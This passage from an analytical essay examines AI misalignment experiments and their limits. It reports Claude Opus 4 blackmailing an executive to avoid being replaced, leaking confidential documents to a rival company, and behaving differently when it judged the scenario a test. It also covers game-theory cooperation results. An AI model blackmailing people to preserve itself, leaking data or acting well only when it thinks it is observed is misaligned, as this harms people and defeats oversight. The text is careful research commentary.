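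The model was Claude Opus 4, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers added a notice that the model was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. They ran this 500 times:

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
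|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |

In the remaining 13.8% of runs, the model didn't commit either way. The percentages correspond to about 59 cases of blackmail in 107 runs, compared with 21 in 324, so chance can't explain the difference.

These results don't establish that the model behaved well because it thought someone was watching. Every run began with the same instructions, and the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and an early choice can influence everything after it. If the model began by treating the executive's plan as an emergency, that could have led it both to state that the situation was real and to resort to blackmail. Or a model already inclined to refuse might have called the situation a test because that made refusal easy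 to explain. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer, so what the model wrote about the situation may not reflect a belief at all.

To find out whether a model's belief about being tested affects its behavior, researchers would have to change that belief. They could randomly give each run evidence that the situation was real or evidence that it was a test, keep everything else the same, and compare all the runs in each group, whatever the model wrote. They would also need to check that the evidence had changed what the model believed.

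The notice was a crude change of this kind. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% or 96% of runs without the notice, depending on whether its goal also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate can't have been above 30%, even if the model blackmailed the executive in every run where it didn't commit itself. If the rest of the set-up was the same, raising the possibility of a test had a large effect. The notice may have made the model expect an observer, made it think that the executive was fictional and the blackmail pointless, or just prompted it to reflect.

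The result may also depend on details of the scenario. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi cites a critic's test suggesting that the model's apparent drive for self-preservation came from a single line in its instructions.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found signs in some runs that models had recognised an evaluation, and chose its main examples from runs where they hadn't mentioned one. It considers this far from enough to rule out unstated awareness, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be reacting to one.

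If later experiments establish that present models behave better when they expect an observer, that would give some support to Nelson and Matolcsi, who hope that a rogue AI will spare humans in case its world is a simulation. But a model that recognises a test knows roughly who designed it and what they approve of, because it has learned from much human writing about the subject. A superintelligence would have to guess what its simulators wanted. It might also act as Claude Opus 4 did in more than half of the runs where that model called the situation real.

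### Whether a written constitution produces deference

Bostrom's cosmic host would influence a superintelligence that cared about the host's norms, without testing it or playing against it. The 2026 critique of the idea includes early tests of whether giving selected present models a constitution, meaning a written statement of principles, makes them more willing to defer to the host.

Models from the same family tended to settle on similar positions, which differed between families. They also remained attached to human interests and human ways of judging, and the constitution did not easily change this. The author describes his work as non-quantitative. The tests concern the attitudes that models express, so we can't infer from them what a model would give up for a cosmic norm.

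Present models' persistent preference for human interests is fairly good news for people who want an AI to protect humans, since the cosmic host might not care about humans at all. It is also evidence against the hope that these models will discover and adopt cosmic norms. But one would expect this preference from systems that learned from human text, and a superintelligence with some other final goal might not share it.

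### How far the evidence reaches

The same difficulty affects the games, because the prisoner's dilemma, Tit for Tat and the advice to build trust all appear many times in models' training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorized strategies are of little help when endings are uncertain and opponents are unfamiliar, and it is hard to explain Gemini's reaction to the 75% setting as repeating a famous strategy. But a model that reasons about a problem may still have learned from people which considerations to weigh.

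Developers' training choices matter too. In Affonso's experiments, the models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. If cooperation followed from strategic competence, as Waser's argument would suggest, the models should have cooperated at more similar rates.

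These models also lack the fixed final goal that the argument from unknown rivals assumes. Researchers usually give them a goal in a sentence, and changing that sentence can change their conduct. In a second scenario in *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents to a rival company in 84% of runs when its stated goal was individual autonomy, and in 2% when its stated goal was to put ethical principles first. This result supports giving machines ethical goals, but it is little evidence of how a machine without them would behave.

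In the experiments described here, the models mostly played against opponents they knew existed, under rules they had been given. A closer test would need a third player. The model could take points from a weak player who can't retaliate, but a stronger player who may or may not exist might later punish it. Researchers could vary the probability of punishment, the delay and the value of the stolen points, and see whether the model stops stealing when the deterrence condition is met. They could also include a stronger player who punishes restraint.
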